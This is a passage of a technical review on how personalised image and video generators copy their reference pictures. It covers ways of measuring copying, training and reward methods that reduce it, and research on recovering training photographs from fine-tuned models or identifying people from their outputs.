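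The correlation is based on only seven models, and VACE-14B and SkyReels-A2 contribute heavily to it. Without them, the published figures for the other five still give a correlation of about 0.84, though that depends largely on Phantom-14B. The name "copying gain" also assumes that the gain comes from copying. Any competent model should do better when the reference shows exactly what it has to produce, and a model that already scores well with other references has less room to improve. The gain alone therefore can't show that a model copies when it shouldn't. But the usual score correlates much more closely with the gain than with performance on the probes, which is hard to explain if the score mainly measures how well a model has learned the subject.

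Scores for individual frames provide more direct evidence of copying. When VACE-14B and SkyReels-A2 received the final view of an object as a reference, their scores dipped in the middle of the camera movement and recovered as the camera approached that view. SkyReels-A2's score fell from 0.845 to 0.823, then rose to 0.870. Both models could reproduce the reference view but were less accurate on the intermediate views.

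To compare the scores with people's judgements, Wang and colleagues asked raters to compare pairs of videos. They collected 2,000 comparisons, 400 for the usual test and 400 for each combination of probe and reference type. The raters' ranking of the models had a correlation of 0.82 to 0.91 with the anchored scores, but only 0.14 with the usual score.

The test designs somewhat exaggerate the contrast. In the anchored comparisons, raters saw the real target, which the automatic score also uses, so the design itself produced some of the agreement. In the usual test, raters were told to prefer the video with fewer unnatural signs of copying when the two were otherwise comparable, which lowers agreement with a score that rewards copying. Even so, 0.14 is very low for a score that many papers use to rank models.

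All the main results concern video of objects and products. Wang and colleagues also tested 50 clips of people talking, and the models ranked in a similar order, with Phantom-14B first. But the references came from the same recordings as the targets, sometimes only 20 frames away, or less than a second. Phantom-14B's face similarity was 0.881, far above the 0.521 between MultiID-Bench's separate photographs, so the task was probably much easier than generating a laughing face in profile from a passport photo.

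The method could work for still pictures, but Wang and colleagues have not tested it on them. It also requires access to the generation process, which companies such as OpenAI and Google do not give outsiders. Wang and colleagues tested two closed video models, Kling O3 and Seedance 2.0, by supplying the incomplete video as an ordinary input and asking the models to fill the holes. Both beat VACE-14B on 30 objects, but this procedure only approximates the real test. An outsider testing a closed image generator has to rely on held-out photographs.

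### A better ruler for objects

The copy-paste score works for faces because face recognisers are good at matching faces despite changes in pose and lighting. CLIP and DINO are much worse at matching a handbag or a cartoon badger under such changes. For *ID-Sim*, Chae, Kolkin and colleagues (2026) trained a network to recognise individual objects and animals, roughly as ArcFace recognises people.

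Their training examples come in threes: a picture of an object, another picture of the same object, and a picture of something similar but different. A third of the 10,000 examples use only real photographs. In another third, an image generator has put the same object in a new setting, and in the rest it has slightly altered the object itself. Training lowers the loss

L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σᵢ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ)) ]

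where s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the two pictures of the same object, each sᵢ⁻ is the similarity to a different object, and τ is a constant. The loss falls when pictures of the same object move together and pictures of different objects move apart. A second loss of the same form compares small patches of the pictures, so that details such as a logo still count.

Chae and colleagues compared ID-Sim with seven existing measures, including CLIP and DINOv3, and it did best in 48 of 49 test setups. Results were closer against vision-language models. On a new set of about 2,000 human judgements of whether two pictures show the same object, ID-Sim had an average precision of 0.406, against 0.335 for Gemini and 0.316 for GPT-5. On DreamBench++, its correlation with human judgements was 0.697, about the same as Gemini's 0.70 and below the 0.748 that GPT-4o reached with the benchmark's original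 instructions. An average precision of 0.406 still leaves many mistakes, so ID-Sim's score for a single picture is not conclusive.

Under their definition of "the same", two factory-identical screwdrivers count as the same object, but a repainted chair counts as a different one, and so does a kitten once it has grown up. The score therefore suits a shop testing pictures of its products, but someone who wants a picture of their old cat as a kitten needs another measure.

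ID-Sim is useful as a replacement for the face recogniser in the held-out test, with one photograph of the handbag as the reference and another as the target. It does not solve the copying problem by itself, because the reference compared with itself still gets a perfect score. If the subject has close look-alikes, the ranking test of Kilrain and colleagues is a useful addition.

### When copying is the right answer

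Many requests, such as the passport photo on the staff badge and much product photography, require the reference to stay unchanged. A shop that wants its shampoo bottle shown on a marble shelf needs the same bottle, with every word on the label intact. According to Photoroom's *Top editing image models maintain product details only 28% of the time* (2026), four image editors from Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs kept the product free of errors in 16.8 to 29 per cent of edits. Photoroom has a reason to publicise the problem because it sells a correction layer, which raised the best model's rate to 38.2 per cent, but wrong words on a label are easy to check.

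For people, the benchmark *Persistent Identity Preservation in Generative Image Models* (September 2026) found too little fidelity in leading models. Its authors also have a commercial interest, since the benchmark includes a Phota Labs product meant to fix this problem. According to *Phota AI* (2026), a page from the reseller invideo, the product trains a private profile of a person or pet from 5 to 50 photos, for between $1.49 and $2.90, and uses it to keep the likeness consistent across several image generators. The finding is still plausible, because MultiID-Bench, whose authors had no such product to sell, also shows general models such as FLUX.1 Kontext losing the person's identity.

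A generator can therefore fail by copying too much or by making unrequested changes, and a test that only penalises copying would favour a generator that makes unrequested changes. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, for example, the prompt simply described the object in the reference image on a white background. VACE-14B mostly returned the reference with small additions such as a shadow, while Phantom-14B tended to turn the object round. VACE-14B's output seems better, since nothing in the prompt called for a new angle.

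The recovery probe shows the same trade-off. VACE-14B scored higher than Phantom-14B when the references came from the target itself (0.920 to 0.881), but lower with other references (0.762 to 0.784). None of the seven models reliably both copied the reference when it matched the request and redrew the subject when it didn't. Wang and colleagues suspect that the training data explains the difference between VACE and Phantom, because Phantom learned from references and targets in different videos, while VACE took both from the same clip.

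Users often want a generator to copy some features and change others. A woman who asks for a picture of herself laughing in profile may want to keep her own glasses and haircut. WithAnyone has an optional second image encoder that carries over more of the hairstyle and accessories as the user turns it up. Xu and colleagues found that this also raises the copy-paste score, which is correct because the image copies more of the reference.

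A good set of test cases specifies, for each prompt, what should change and what should stay the same. It also helps to use the same reference twice, once with a prompt that matches it and once with a prompt that contradicts it. For the matching prompt, similarity to the reference is the right measure. The copy-paste score does not apply there because the target and the reference are the same picture, so the angle between them is zero.

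### What to report

A reader can judge a claim about copying if the report on the test includes:

- how many subjects the testers used, whether the people depicted agreed, and whether the generator could have seen the target pictures in training;
- the full prompts, with a note of what each one should change and what it should preserve;
- target similarity, reference similarity and the copy-paste score side by side, and the recognition networks behind them;
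- the same three numbers for a pasted reference and, if possible, for a third real photograph;
- the number of pictures per prompt and the share with a copy-paste score above 0.5, without discarding the bad ones;
- separate results for requests where copying was right;
- a random sample of outputs, each beside its reference and target;
- who ran the test, and whether they sell one of the systems in it.

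## How to train a generator that copies less

When a generator copies, the cause usually lies in its training examples. An adapter or a general model learns from examples that each contain a reference image, a prompt and a target picture. The easiest way to make an example is to cut the face out of a photograph, then use the cut-out as the reference and the whole photograph as the target. This method works with almost any large collection of captioned photographs because it needs only one picture of each person, but it also teaches the model to paste the reference face into its output.

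### Why reconstruction rewards pasting

In flow matching, the network receives a mixture of picture and noise, xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + tε, and has to predict ε − x₀. Rearranging the mixture gives

ε − x₀ = (xₜ − x₀) / t

The network already receives xₜ and t, so it needs only x₀, the clean picture, to compute the correct output. If the reference is the face from that same picture, the network can compute the correct output for the face exactly, and its loss there falls to zero.

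Pasting minimises the training loss. A network that had learned what the woman looks like, but did not copy, would have a higher loss. When t is close to 1, the mixture is almost pure noise, and her face in the target image might be solemn or laughing, turned left or right. The best this network can do is predict an average of the possibilities, which adds to its loss on every example.

Developers still train models to reconstruct the reference photograph because the alternative needs several photographs of each person, and Xu and colleagues note that few datasets have them. They list InstantID among the methods trained by reconstruction. InstantID never receives the reference's pixels, yet it is among the methods that copy most on their benchmark, so giving a model less of the reference is not enough to prevent copying. The face embedding it uses seems to retain a good deal about the particular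 photograph, and reconstruction teaches the model to use that information.

### Overfitting on a handful of pictures

Fine-tuning methods such as DreamBooth copy for a related reason. They train the model repeatedly on the user's few pictures, which serve as the training targets. A run of 1,000 steps on four photographs, with one photograph per step, uses each photograph 250 times. By then the model can lower its loss by memorising a passport photo's flat light and closed mouth along with the face.

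There are four ordinary remedies, all of them rules of thumb whose best settings differ between models:

- **Fewer steps.** A model usually learns a likeness before it memorises the photographs. Saving a copy of the weights every hundred steps lets the developer test each one against a photograph kept out of training, and stop when target similarity levels off while the copy-paste score still climbs.
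- **Lower rank.** A LoRA of rank 4 holds a sixteenth as many numbers as one of rank 64. The smaller file has less room for the photographs, though it may also lose a tattoo or a patterned scarf.
- **Prior preservation.** Mixing in pictures of other people helps the model to keep what it knows about faces in general, including how they look in profile. In Ruiz and colleagues' tests, it cost a little likeness.
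- **Varied pictures.** If all four photographs show the woman in front of the same beige wall, nothing in the loss separates her from the wall. Different angles, expressions, lighting and clothes leave her face as the main thing the pictures have in common. Captions that mention the wall or the smile also help, because the model can then attach those things to words instead of to her.

Variety in the training images matters most, because the other three measures only limit how thoroughly the model learns a bad set of images. Twenty frames from one video, for example, are not much better than one photograph.

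### The AnyPhoto ablation

Yuan provides the most detailed evidence on what causes and fixes copying in models that work from a reference image without fine-tuning. Yuan's AnyPhoto places several people in one picture at positions the user chooses. Yuan added its parts one at a time and tested each version on the benchmark's pictures of three or four people, an experiment known as an ablation.

| Version | Target similarity | Reference similarity | Copy-paste score |
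|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 0.160 | 0.161 | 0.002 |
| + location canvas | 0.486 | 0.821 | 0.483 |
| + identity modulation | 0.494 | 0.836 | 0.518 |
| + swapped and degraded references | 0.215 | 0.278 | 0.071 |
| + face-similarity loss (finished model) | 0.424 | 0.587 | 0.186 |
| Finished model without identity modulation | 0.365 | 0.583 | 0.276 |

The basic model receives the face images directly, and a mask restricts which parts of the new picture can use each face. The model copies very little because the people in its pictures barely resemble those in the face images.

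The location canvas replaces that mask. The program resizes each reference face, pastes it onto a blank canvas where the person should appear, and discards the tokens from the blank parts. It then gives the remaining tokens the same position labels as the new picture's tokens at that spot. The faces appear in the right place, but during training the model receives the finished face exactly where it has to draw it. Reference similarity rises to 0.821 and the copy-paste score to 0.483.

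Identity modulation adds an ArcFace embedding of each person. A small network turns the embedding into an adjustment that applies in every layer, so that the model keeps giving weight to the features that identify the person. At this stage, identity modulation slightly increases copying, because the model is still trained only on the reconstruction loss, and the easiest way to lower that loss is to reproduce the whole input face more exactly.

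The next version swaps the reference for another photograph of the same person, with a probability that rises from zero to one half over the first 60,000 training steps. It also blurs the reference or shifts its colours. The copy-paste score falls from 0.518 to 0.071, but the likeness is lost too, with target similarity dropping to 0.215, not far above the basic model's. When the reference no longer shows the image the model must reconstruct, the reconstruction loss does little to teach the model that two different photographs show the same woman, especially as her face may fill only a small part of the picture.

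The face-similarity loss supplies that reason. Using the same rearrangement as above, the program estimates the clean picture from a single prediction, crops the face and compares its embedding with the real one:

L = flow-matching loss + 0.1 · (1 − cosine similarity of the two faces)

Target similarity recovers to 0.424, while the copy-paste score rises only to 0.186. A smile or a shadow affects a face recogniser's output far less than it affects a pixel loss, so the model can reduce the new loss term without copying the rest of the reference.

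In the last row, Yuan removes identity modulation from the finished model. Likeness gets worse and copying rises from 0.186 to 0.276. Identity modulation encouraged copying under the reconstruction loss alone but reduces it once the model also has an identity loss, which is a good reason to test components in combination.

Both versions that paste faces have a higher target similarity than the finished model, so a developer who chose by that score alone would have released one of them. The ablation doesn't separate the effects of swapping and degradation, because Yuan introduced them together. The table also has only one figure per version, with no measure of how much repeated runs would vary.

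### Training on different photographs of the same person

Swapping references requires a dataset with many photographs of each person. Xu and colleagues built one, MultiID-2M, to train WithAnyone, and Yuan later used part of it for AnyPhoto. They gathered about a million individual photographs of some 3,000 celebrities and grouped them by ArcFace embedding. They then searched for several names at once to find group photographs, and named each face whose similarity to the centre of a celebrity's group exceeded 0.4. This produced 500,000 group photographs with separate reference pictures for the people in them. The dataset also includes 1.5 million group photographs without names, which are used only for reconstruction.

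WithAnyone still begins with reconstruction, because it is easier to learn and can use all the pictures. For the first 20,000 steps, every caption is a dummy such as "two people", which focuses training on the faces. The next 40,000 steps use full captions. In the paired phase that follows, half of the examples use one photograph of a person as the reference and a different photograph of the same person as the target. A final phase uses selected high-quality pictures and stylised versions to improve visual quality.

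Two further losses act throughout. One compares the generated face with the face in the target picture. ArcFace needs the positions of the eyes, nose and mouth, which are hard to find in a half-finished picture, so the program takes them from the target picture. This lets it apply the loss at every noise level. The other is a contrastive loss, similar to the one used to train ID-Sim. It pulls the generated face towards a reference picture of the same person and away from other people's faces. The program can draw 4,096 of these other faces for each example from the labelled collection, whereas a single training batch would supply only 63.

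On pictures of two people, the full model has a target similarity of 0.405 and a copy-paste score of 0.161. Removing only the paired phase changes these scores to 0.406 and 0.239, so pairing reduces measured copying by about a third with almost no change in likeness.

The contrastive loss increases both likeness and copying, even though it is part of a recipe for reducing copying. With a pool of only 63 strangers, target similarity is 0.368 and the copy-paste score is 0.074. The larger pool raises both. This makes sense because the loss pulls the face towards a reference picture. The paired examples limit the copying.

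On single-person pictures, WithAnyone copies about as little as the general models UNO and OmniGen2 but produces much better likenesses. The remaining copying may come partly from the half of the paired-phase examples in which the reference face is still taken from the target picture.

Pairing also makes consent harder to obtain, because developers need people who will supply a varied set of photographs instead of one.

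For objects and animals, generators can make the training pairs. *PSR* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) starts with a synthetic scene containing several subjects, cuts out each subject and has FLUX.1 Kontext redraw it somewhere new. The redrawn picture becomes the reference and the original scene becomes the target. About 350,000 such examples remained after filtering. Any copying by Kontext could carry over into the data, though, because a subject redrawn in its old pose teaches the new model to keep that pose. Faces are harder. *UMO* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found that the likeness in synthetic pairs was rather low, so it filtered them strictly and used them only to supplement frames from real videos.

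### Pairing across videos

Video makes real pairs easier to find, because the same person or product appears in many shots. The distance between the two shots may matter a great deal. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why the video model VACE-14B copies more than Phantom-14B. Phantom's developers used CLIP to find the same subject in a different video. VACE's developers cut the reference out of the same clip the model was trained to reproduce and made simple alterations to it, and so did the developers of SkyReels-A2, the other model that copies heavily.

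The effect of adding reference images also fits this explanation. Both Phantom models kept improving in the viewpoint test as the number of references rose from none to three, gaining about 0.05. VACE-14B gained 0.03 from the first reference and nothing from the next two. Extra views should help a model that has learned to combine them, but a model that copies a single reference needs only the closest one.

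This is suggestive, but it is not a controlled experiment, because the models also differ in architecture, size and how they take in references. Phantom is the only one of the seven whose developers strictly paired across videos. The results for the small models are also mixed, which calls for caution. Phantom-1.3B and VACE-1.3B have the same average copying gain. Phantom-1.3B gained less than VACE-1.3B from references that contained the answer in the viewpoint test (0.014 against 0.037), but more in the recovery test (0.115 against 0.092). Settling the matter would require training one model twice, changing only the pairing. WithAnyone's ablation comes much closer to that, and it supports the same conclusion.

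Pairing everything across videos may also be why Phantom-14B redraws subjects that it should copy. Wang and colleagues say that how to teach a model when to copy is an open problem. It could be worth trying to keep both kinds of example and distinguish them in the captions. If the caption describes the reference as it is, the target should be the same picture. If it describes another pose or expression, the target should be another photograph. When the examples are mixed at random and the captions are vague, the model has no information about which is wanted.

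### When the reward is likeness

Many developers now add a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates pictures and a program scores them. In a common version, called GRPO, the model makes a group of pictures for the same prompt, and each picture's reward r is compared with the rest of the group:

advantage = (r − group average) / group standard deviation

Training then makes pictures with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If the reward is similarity to the reference, the reference itself would score highest, so the model can learn to copy it.

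UMO illustrates how rewarding similarity to the reference can lead to copying even when the training data should discourage it. Cheng and colleagues took the references for each scene from other clips of the same long video, but their reward is the cosine similarity between the generated face and the reference face. On single-person pictures, Xu and colleagues measured a copy-paste score of 0.359 for UMO, the highest of any generator they tested. UMO's two base models scored about 0.14. Target similarity also rose, to 0.458, but pasting the reference face would have raised it too.

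PSR uses a similar reward for objects and animals. It finds each subject in the reference and in the new picture, crops both, and compares them with DINO. The supplement to *PSR* reports that this reward alone tends to produce copy-and-paste, though it supports the claim with example pictures and gives no rate. The full method therefore combines three rewards:

R = 0.4 · subject similarity + 0.4 · prompt-following + 0.2 · visual appeal

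A vision-language model scores the second part, and a network trained on people's preferences scores the third. After this stage, the model's subject similarity rose from 0.559 to 0.673 and its prompt-following from 0.712 to 0.783. The benchmark uses the same three kinds of score as the training, so these gains are less impressive than they look. The benchmark's prompts about actions, such as a chicken pecking at the ground, are a better test of copying, because a pasted animal keeps its old pose. On these prompts, PSR has the highest subject similarity of the models compared (0.741) but scores only 0.739 for prompt-following, against 0.895 for OmniGen2.

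Two other papers measured what happens when likeness dominates the reward. *From Competition to Synergy* (Huang, Shu and colleagues, 2025) trained UNO with a likeness reward and HPS-v3, a network trained on human preferences to score prompt-following and appeal. *DivRL* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained FLUX.1 Kontext with rewards for identity and for structural diversity, or how much the subject's layout differs from the reference. The DINO figures in the upper and lower halves of the table come from different benchmarks.

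| Model and reward | DINO | Other measure |
|---|---|---|
| UNO before this training | 0.760 | HPS-v3 7.87 |
| Likeness and HPS-v3, equal weights | 0.861 | HPS-v3 4.12 |
| The same, HPS-v3 weighted 1.5 times | 0.801 | HPS-v3 7.56 |
| Customized-GRPO | 0.812 | HPS-v3 8.32 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext before this training | 0.594 | diversity 0.433 |
| Identity only | 0.670 | diversity 0.383 |
| Diversity only | 0.520 | diversity 0.489 |
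| DivRL, both | 0.600 | diversity 0.453 |

The identity-only version of DivRL is the clearest measured case of a reward producing copies, because it has the same starting model and training pictures as the other versions. Adding a second reward does not always help. When Huang and colleagues weighted their rewards equally, the model learned the subject so rigidly that it largely stopped following the prompt.

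Their remedy, Customized-GRPO, changes how the two rewards combine. Suppose the prompt is "a cat in a police outfit", and one picture in the group pastes the cat and leaves out the outfit. Its advantage might be +2 for likeness and −2 for the prompt. With weights of one half each, these cancel, and training does nothing about the paste. Customized-GRPO adds a term that depends on whether the two agree:

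0.5 · tanh(likeness advantage × prompt advantage)

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. For the pasted cat, the term is about −0.5, so training now discourages that picture. If a picture does well on both, the term adds to its reward. If it does badly on both, the method reverses the sign so that the picture doesn't benefit.

The weights also change during generation. The prompt's weight is 0.7 in the early steps, which settle the composition, and 0.3 in the late steps, which fill in the detail. Reversing that order made both scores much worse than before training (DINO 0.613 and HPS-v3 5.58).

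People comparing the two directly preferred Customized-GRPO to the original UNO for likeness in 54 per cent of cases and preferred UNO in 21 per cent. It is less clear that Customized-GRPO copies less than UNO. HPS-v3 was part of the reward, so it is not an independent test, and CLIP-T, which was not part of the reward, fell from 0.304 to 0.301. Customized-GRPO's DINO score of 0.812 is also above the 0.774 that Ruiz and colleagues found between real photographs of the same subject, which is a reason to suspect copying if the two figures are comparable.

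DivRL deals with copying more directly, by rewarding change. The program divides a picture into a grid and records how similar each patch is to every other patch. Two pictures of a dog sitting in the same position give similar records even if the backgrounds differ, while a running dog gives another pattern. The diversity reward is 1 minus the correlation between the two records. For the first 3,200 steps, this is the only reward, and the model explores new poses, some of which lose the subject. For the next 3,200, identity acts as a threshold:

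R = diversity, if identity ≥ 0.5

R = diversity − 5 · (0.5 − identity)², if identity < 0.5

A picture at 0.4, just below the threshold, loses only 0.05, while one at 0.1 loses 0.8. Above the threshold, further likeness adds no reward, so an exact copy of the reference has no advantage over a new picture with a good likeness. This is the best idea among these methods because it removes the incentive to copy rather than offsetting it with another reward.

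The measured effect is modest, however. Diversity rose from 0.433 to 0.453, and the subject's outline overlapped with the reference's exactly as much as before (0.694). When the program used a fine grid, the model also raised its diversity score just by adding texture, and averaging neighbouring patches was needed to stop this. Since the reward favours change whatever the prompt says, it would also be wrong for the staff badge.

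All of these likeness rewards use the reference. A developer with several photographs of each subject could instead score the generated picture against a pool of the subject's other photographs. This would reduce the incentive to paste the reference face but not remove it, because in MultiID-Bench's single-person pictures a pasted face still scores higher than every generator on similarity to an unseen photograph. The reward would still need a term that checks whether the picture follows the prompt's expression and pose, or a penalty on the copy-paste score.

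### Keeping people apart in group pictures

In group pictures, identity can also leak between people, so that a friend comes out with the user's eyes. One defence is to control which parts of the model can exchange information. AnyPhoto uses what Yuan calls identity-isolated attention, in which the tokens of each reference face can attend to the prompt, the new picture and other tokens of the same face, but not to the tokens of another face. Features can still mix in the new picture, which has to draw on every face to combine them. Yuan reports mixed and swapped faces when people's positions overlap heavily. If the user supplies two faces and asks for three people, the model assigns the identities unpredictably. The ablation doesn't test the model without the isolation, so its contribution is unknown.

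UMO uses a reward for the same purpose. The program finds all the faces in the new picture and matches them to the references in whichever way gives the highest total similarity. It then counts the similarity of matched pairs as positive and that of all other pairs as negative. Suppose the left face scores 0.6 against the user and 0.3 against the friend, and the right face scores 0.5 and 0.4. The best match makes the left face the user and the right face the friend, and the reward is

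(0.6 + 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5) / 4 = 0.05

If the right face no longer has the user's eyes and its similarity to her falls to 0.1, the reward rises to 0.15. A reward that counted only the matched pairs would stay the same.

To measure the mixing, Cheng and colleagues propose ID-Conf. For each reference person, it takes the two generated faces that resemble them most:

ID-Conf = 1 − (second-highest similarity / highest similarity)

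Despite the metric's name, a higher value means less confusion. For the user in the example, it rises from 1 − 0.5/0.6 = 0.17 before the correction to 1 − 0.1/0.6 = 0.83 after it. Because the metric is a ratio, it can be high even when neither face is a good likeness, so it needs to be reported with a similarity score.

On a benchmark with several subjects per picture, training UNO with a reward that penalises resemblance to the wrong person raised its face similarity from 31.82 to 69.09 and its ID-Conf, which is higher when the model confuses people less, from 61.06 to 78.06 (both scores are multiplied by 100). A reward for likeness to a single reference raised similarity almost as much, to 65.16, but raised ID-Conf only to 65.28. The penalty therefore accounts for most of the improvement in ID-Conf.

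Xu and colleagues' results for two people are less favourable to UMO. Their blending score, where lower is better, is 0.111 for UMO, 0.112 for OmniGen2 and 0.082 for UNO. UNO's score is misleadingly low because its faces don't resemble anyone very closely, but UMO has no clear advantage over OmniGen2 either. UMO's copy-paste score of 0.176 is more than twice OmniGen2's 0.081. A face copied from one person's photo is unlikely to include another person's features, so training only against mixing may increase copying.

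Averaging identity scores over everyone in a picture can hide who has changed. If an edit improves the user's face and spoils her friend's, the average could stay the same. *Cross-Person Identity Change Under Source-Coupled Multi-Human Generation* (2026) examined this with two-person pictures from UniPortrait, a face adapter. When the generator received the identity of only the person it was meant to change, average identity similarity fell broadly. Supplying both identities gave better results for both people. The experiment covers only two-person pictures from one generator, but it supports scoring each person separately.

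## What personalised models and their pictures give away

An image generator that never copies its training photographs in ordinary use may still retain enough information for an attacker to recover some of them. Suppose a woman has trained a LoRA on five photographs of herself and wants to post the file online, along with some portraits she made with it. Someone who has the file may be able to recover the photographs, and even the portraits alone may be enough to identify her.

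### Recovering photographs from the file

Fine-tuning starts from a public model and changes it with a handful of pictures, so whatever differs between the two models comes largely from those pictures. A stranger can usually make the comparison, because a fine-tuned model's page names its base model. A LoRA file consists of nothing but the difference. Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, describe the relation roughly as

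p′(x) ∝ p(x)^(1−λ) · q(x)^λ

Here p(x) is how likely the base model is to produce a picture x, p′(x) is the same for the fine-tuned model, and q describes the training pictures. λ lies between 0 and 1 and grows with the length of training. A stranger who has both models knows p and p′, so the main unknown is q. The fine-tuned model alone reveals less, because most of its output reflects the base model's training.

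Wu and colleagues tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten paintings by each of 20 artists and four to six photographs of each of 30 objects. They fine-tuned two models on each set, one with DreamBooth and one with a LoRA of rank 64. They also tested ten models from Hugging Face whose makers had published the training pictures, which let them check the results. Their method returns as many candidates as there were training pictures, and the copy detector SSCD then compares the candidates with the training pictures. They counted a similarity above 0.7 as a recovery, or above 0.6 by a looser standard.

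| Training pictures recovered, per cent | DreamBooth, above 0.7 | DreamBooth, above 0.6 | LoRA, above 0.7 | LoRA, above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 6 | 22 | 1 | 5 |
| Objects | 25 | 45 | 4 | 18 |
| Hugging Face models | 13 | 38 | 2 | 11 |

The paper's summary puts the rate at about 20 per cent in most cases, which fits the looser threshold better than the strict one. Even the strict figures are far higher than ordinary use would reveal. When the researchers just generated pictures from the training caption and picked the likeliest candidates, they recovered at most 3 per cent.

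The closest match to the woman's file is the LoRA trained on a few photographs of an object. If a stranger can recover 4 per cent of the training photographs and each file was trained on five, they would recover on average one photograph from every five files, or nearly one from each file at the looser threshold. This is only a rough guide, because neither of the two main sets consists of photographs of people's faces, and the real models the paper lists depict things like a cat, a game character and Mr Potato Head. The low LoRA figures for the Hugging Face models may also be partly due to the size of the training sets. Recovery gets harder as the number of pictures grows, and the listed LoRAs had 14 to 138 pictures each, while the DreamBooth models had only five or six.

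Recovery also depends on the caption. For four of the artists, Wu and colleagues recovered 35 per cent of the paintings at the looser threshold when they knew the exact training caption, 15 per cent with captions they partly inferred from the weights, and none with an empty caption. Hiding the caption therefore gives some protection, but it is poorly suited to a LoRA because other people need the trigger word to use the file.

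Other defences damaged the model. Blanking out a square in each training picture cut recovery from 35 to 8 per cent, and stronger random distortions cut it to 3 per cent, but the squares and distortions then appeared in the generated pictures. Training one model on an object and an artist together cut recovery from 55 to 18 per cent and halved the DINO score. An illustrator whose drawings someone used without permission may be glad that the leak is hard to prevent, because a recovered drawing is evidence that the model was trained on it.

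### Checking whether a picture was used

Membership inference is narrower, since the stranger already has a picture and only wants to know whether the model was trained on it. The obvious test, adding noise to the picture and seeing how well the model removes it, hardly works because a good model also does well on pictures it has never seen.

Cha, Murata and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Local Conditional Fit for Diffusion Model Membership Inference*, use the caption instead. Their test, LoFIT, has the model predict the noise added to a picture, first with the picture's own caption and then with other captions. It then measures whether moving the first prediction slightly towards the others would reduce the error. Training pictures leave less room for improvement because training has already fitted the model to each picture and its caption together.

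The measure is AUROC, the chance that a test scores a random training picture above a random picture from outside the training set; random guessing gives 0.5. On nine fine-tuned models, LoFIT scored between 0.81 and 0.98, while the obvious test never exceeded 0.58. On a base model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, LoFIT scored only 0.60. Fine-tuning reveals much more because the model is trained on each picture many times. The fine-tuning sets held between 416 and 10,000 pictures, so the results do not cover models tuned on five, though fewer pictures would probably make the test easier.

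Even with a high score, a match may be false. With a threshold that wrongly flags 1 per cent of pictures outside the training set, Cha and colleagues caught 72 per cent of the training pictures in their best case and 13 per cent in their worst. If somebody ran the best version on 10,000 photographs, five of them from the training set, it would flag three or four of those five and about 100 others. The test is much more useful to somebody who has one photograph and a good reason to suspect that it was used in training.

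LoFIT requires access to the model's noise predictions, which anybody who downloads the file has. Keeping the file on a server helps but may not be enough. The test in *Noise as a Probe* (Lian, Cai and colleagues, 2026) requires only the finished pictures and the ability to choose the starting noise. It works because the last noising step in training does not quite erase the picture. In Stable Diffusion the factor √ᾱₜ, which scales the picture, is still 0.068 at that step, and a fine-tuned model learns to use the faint trace that remains. The test reached an AUC (the same measure) of 0.90 and caught 22 per cent of training pictures with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. A service can block it by choosing the noise itself. *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* (2026) describes a test that varies the prompt, but in Cha and colleagues' comparison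 it did little better than guessing on fine-tuned models.

People learn little from a match if the LoRA is posted under the woman's own name, since they already know it was trained on photographs of her. A match matters more if she uses a pseudonym, because somebody who suspects it is her could test the photo on her staff page. It also matters when being in the training set is itself sensitive, as with a model fine-tuned on images of a clinic's patients.

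Personalised models can also expose people in the base model's training data. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to reduce that leakage without ending it, but *Shake to Leak* (Li, Hong and colleagues, 2024) found that fine-tuning on deliberately manipulated pictures increases it. The study targeted 40 celebrities in an early version of Stable Diffusion. In the worst case, the number of extractable training pictures rose from almost none to an average of 15.8 per celebrity, and membership inference improved by 5.4 percentage points. A large base model has not fitted any one celebrity as closely as it could, and training it further to fit that celebrity brings out more of what it memorised. The finding matters more to companies that let customers upload training data than to somebody fine-tuning on her own selfies, who is not using manipulated pictures.

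### What face recognition can match

Dai and colleagues designed IDDM to make it harder for face recognition to match published portraits to the user. They assume that a stranger has the portraits but not the photographs or the model.

IDDM needs eight photographs, which it divides into two groups of four. It then repeats three steps, ten times by default:

1. It briefly trains the model on the first four photographs, which never change.
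2. It freezes the model and slightly alters the pixels of the other four, so that the faces the model reconstructs from them become harder to recognise.
3. It continues training on the altered photographs.

IDDM alternates between personalising the model and altering the photographs because personalisation keeps restoring the likeness. Alterations that worked against an early version of the model may fail once it has learned the face better. IDDM uses the altered photographs only in training, whereas protective perturbations are applied to published photos.

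In the second step, IDDM measures recognisability with four face recognisers. Each gives a cosine similarity s between the reconstructed face and the user's average embedding. IDDM lowers a weighted average of these similarities, with weights proportional to exp(s/0.03). A recogniser at 0.6 therefore gets about 28 times the weight of one at 0.5, so training concentrates on whichever still recognises the user best.

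The setting ρ trades privacy against likeness. Each round has eight small alterations, and ρ is the share used to keep the photographs suitable for training. The rest hide the identity. At ρ = 0.5, four alterations serve each purpose. At the default of 0.1, the published formula rounds 0.8 down to zero, so all eight hide the identity.

Ordinary DreamBooth pictures of 50 people from the CelebA-HQ dataset had an average ArcFace similarity of 0.69 to real photographs. The prompt was "a photo of sks person", where "sks" is the rare string that stands for the user. IDDM lowered the similarity to 0.43 at ρ = 0.1, 0.51 at 0.3 and 0.53 at 0.5, but it also made image quality worse. On FID, which measures how far a group of generated pictures differs from real ones (lower is better), DreamBooth scored 158, and IDDM scored 213, 173 and 172 at the same settings. Most of the change comes between 0.1 and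 0.3, so raising ρ further reduces privacy with very little gain in quality. With a LoRA in place of full DreamBooth training, IDDM lowered similarity from 0.62 to 0.43 at the default setting.

The protection this gives depends on the recogniser, the prompt and the kind of search. The first three rows below show how often a recogniser accepted a picture as the right person, at a threshold that wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000. The last row shows how often the right person came first in a search, using the VGGFace2 dataset.

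| Per cent, without IDDM / with IDDM | "a photo of sks person" | "a dslr portrait of sks person" |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, average of seven recognisers | 94 / 62 | 69 / 23 |
| Accepted by R100 | 96 / 83 | 86 / 40 |
| Accepted by QMagFace | 89 / 21 | 30 / 2 |
| Ranked first in a search, average of three | 99 / 97 | 94 / 75 |

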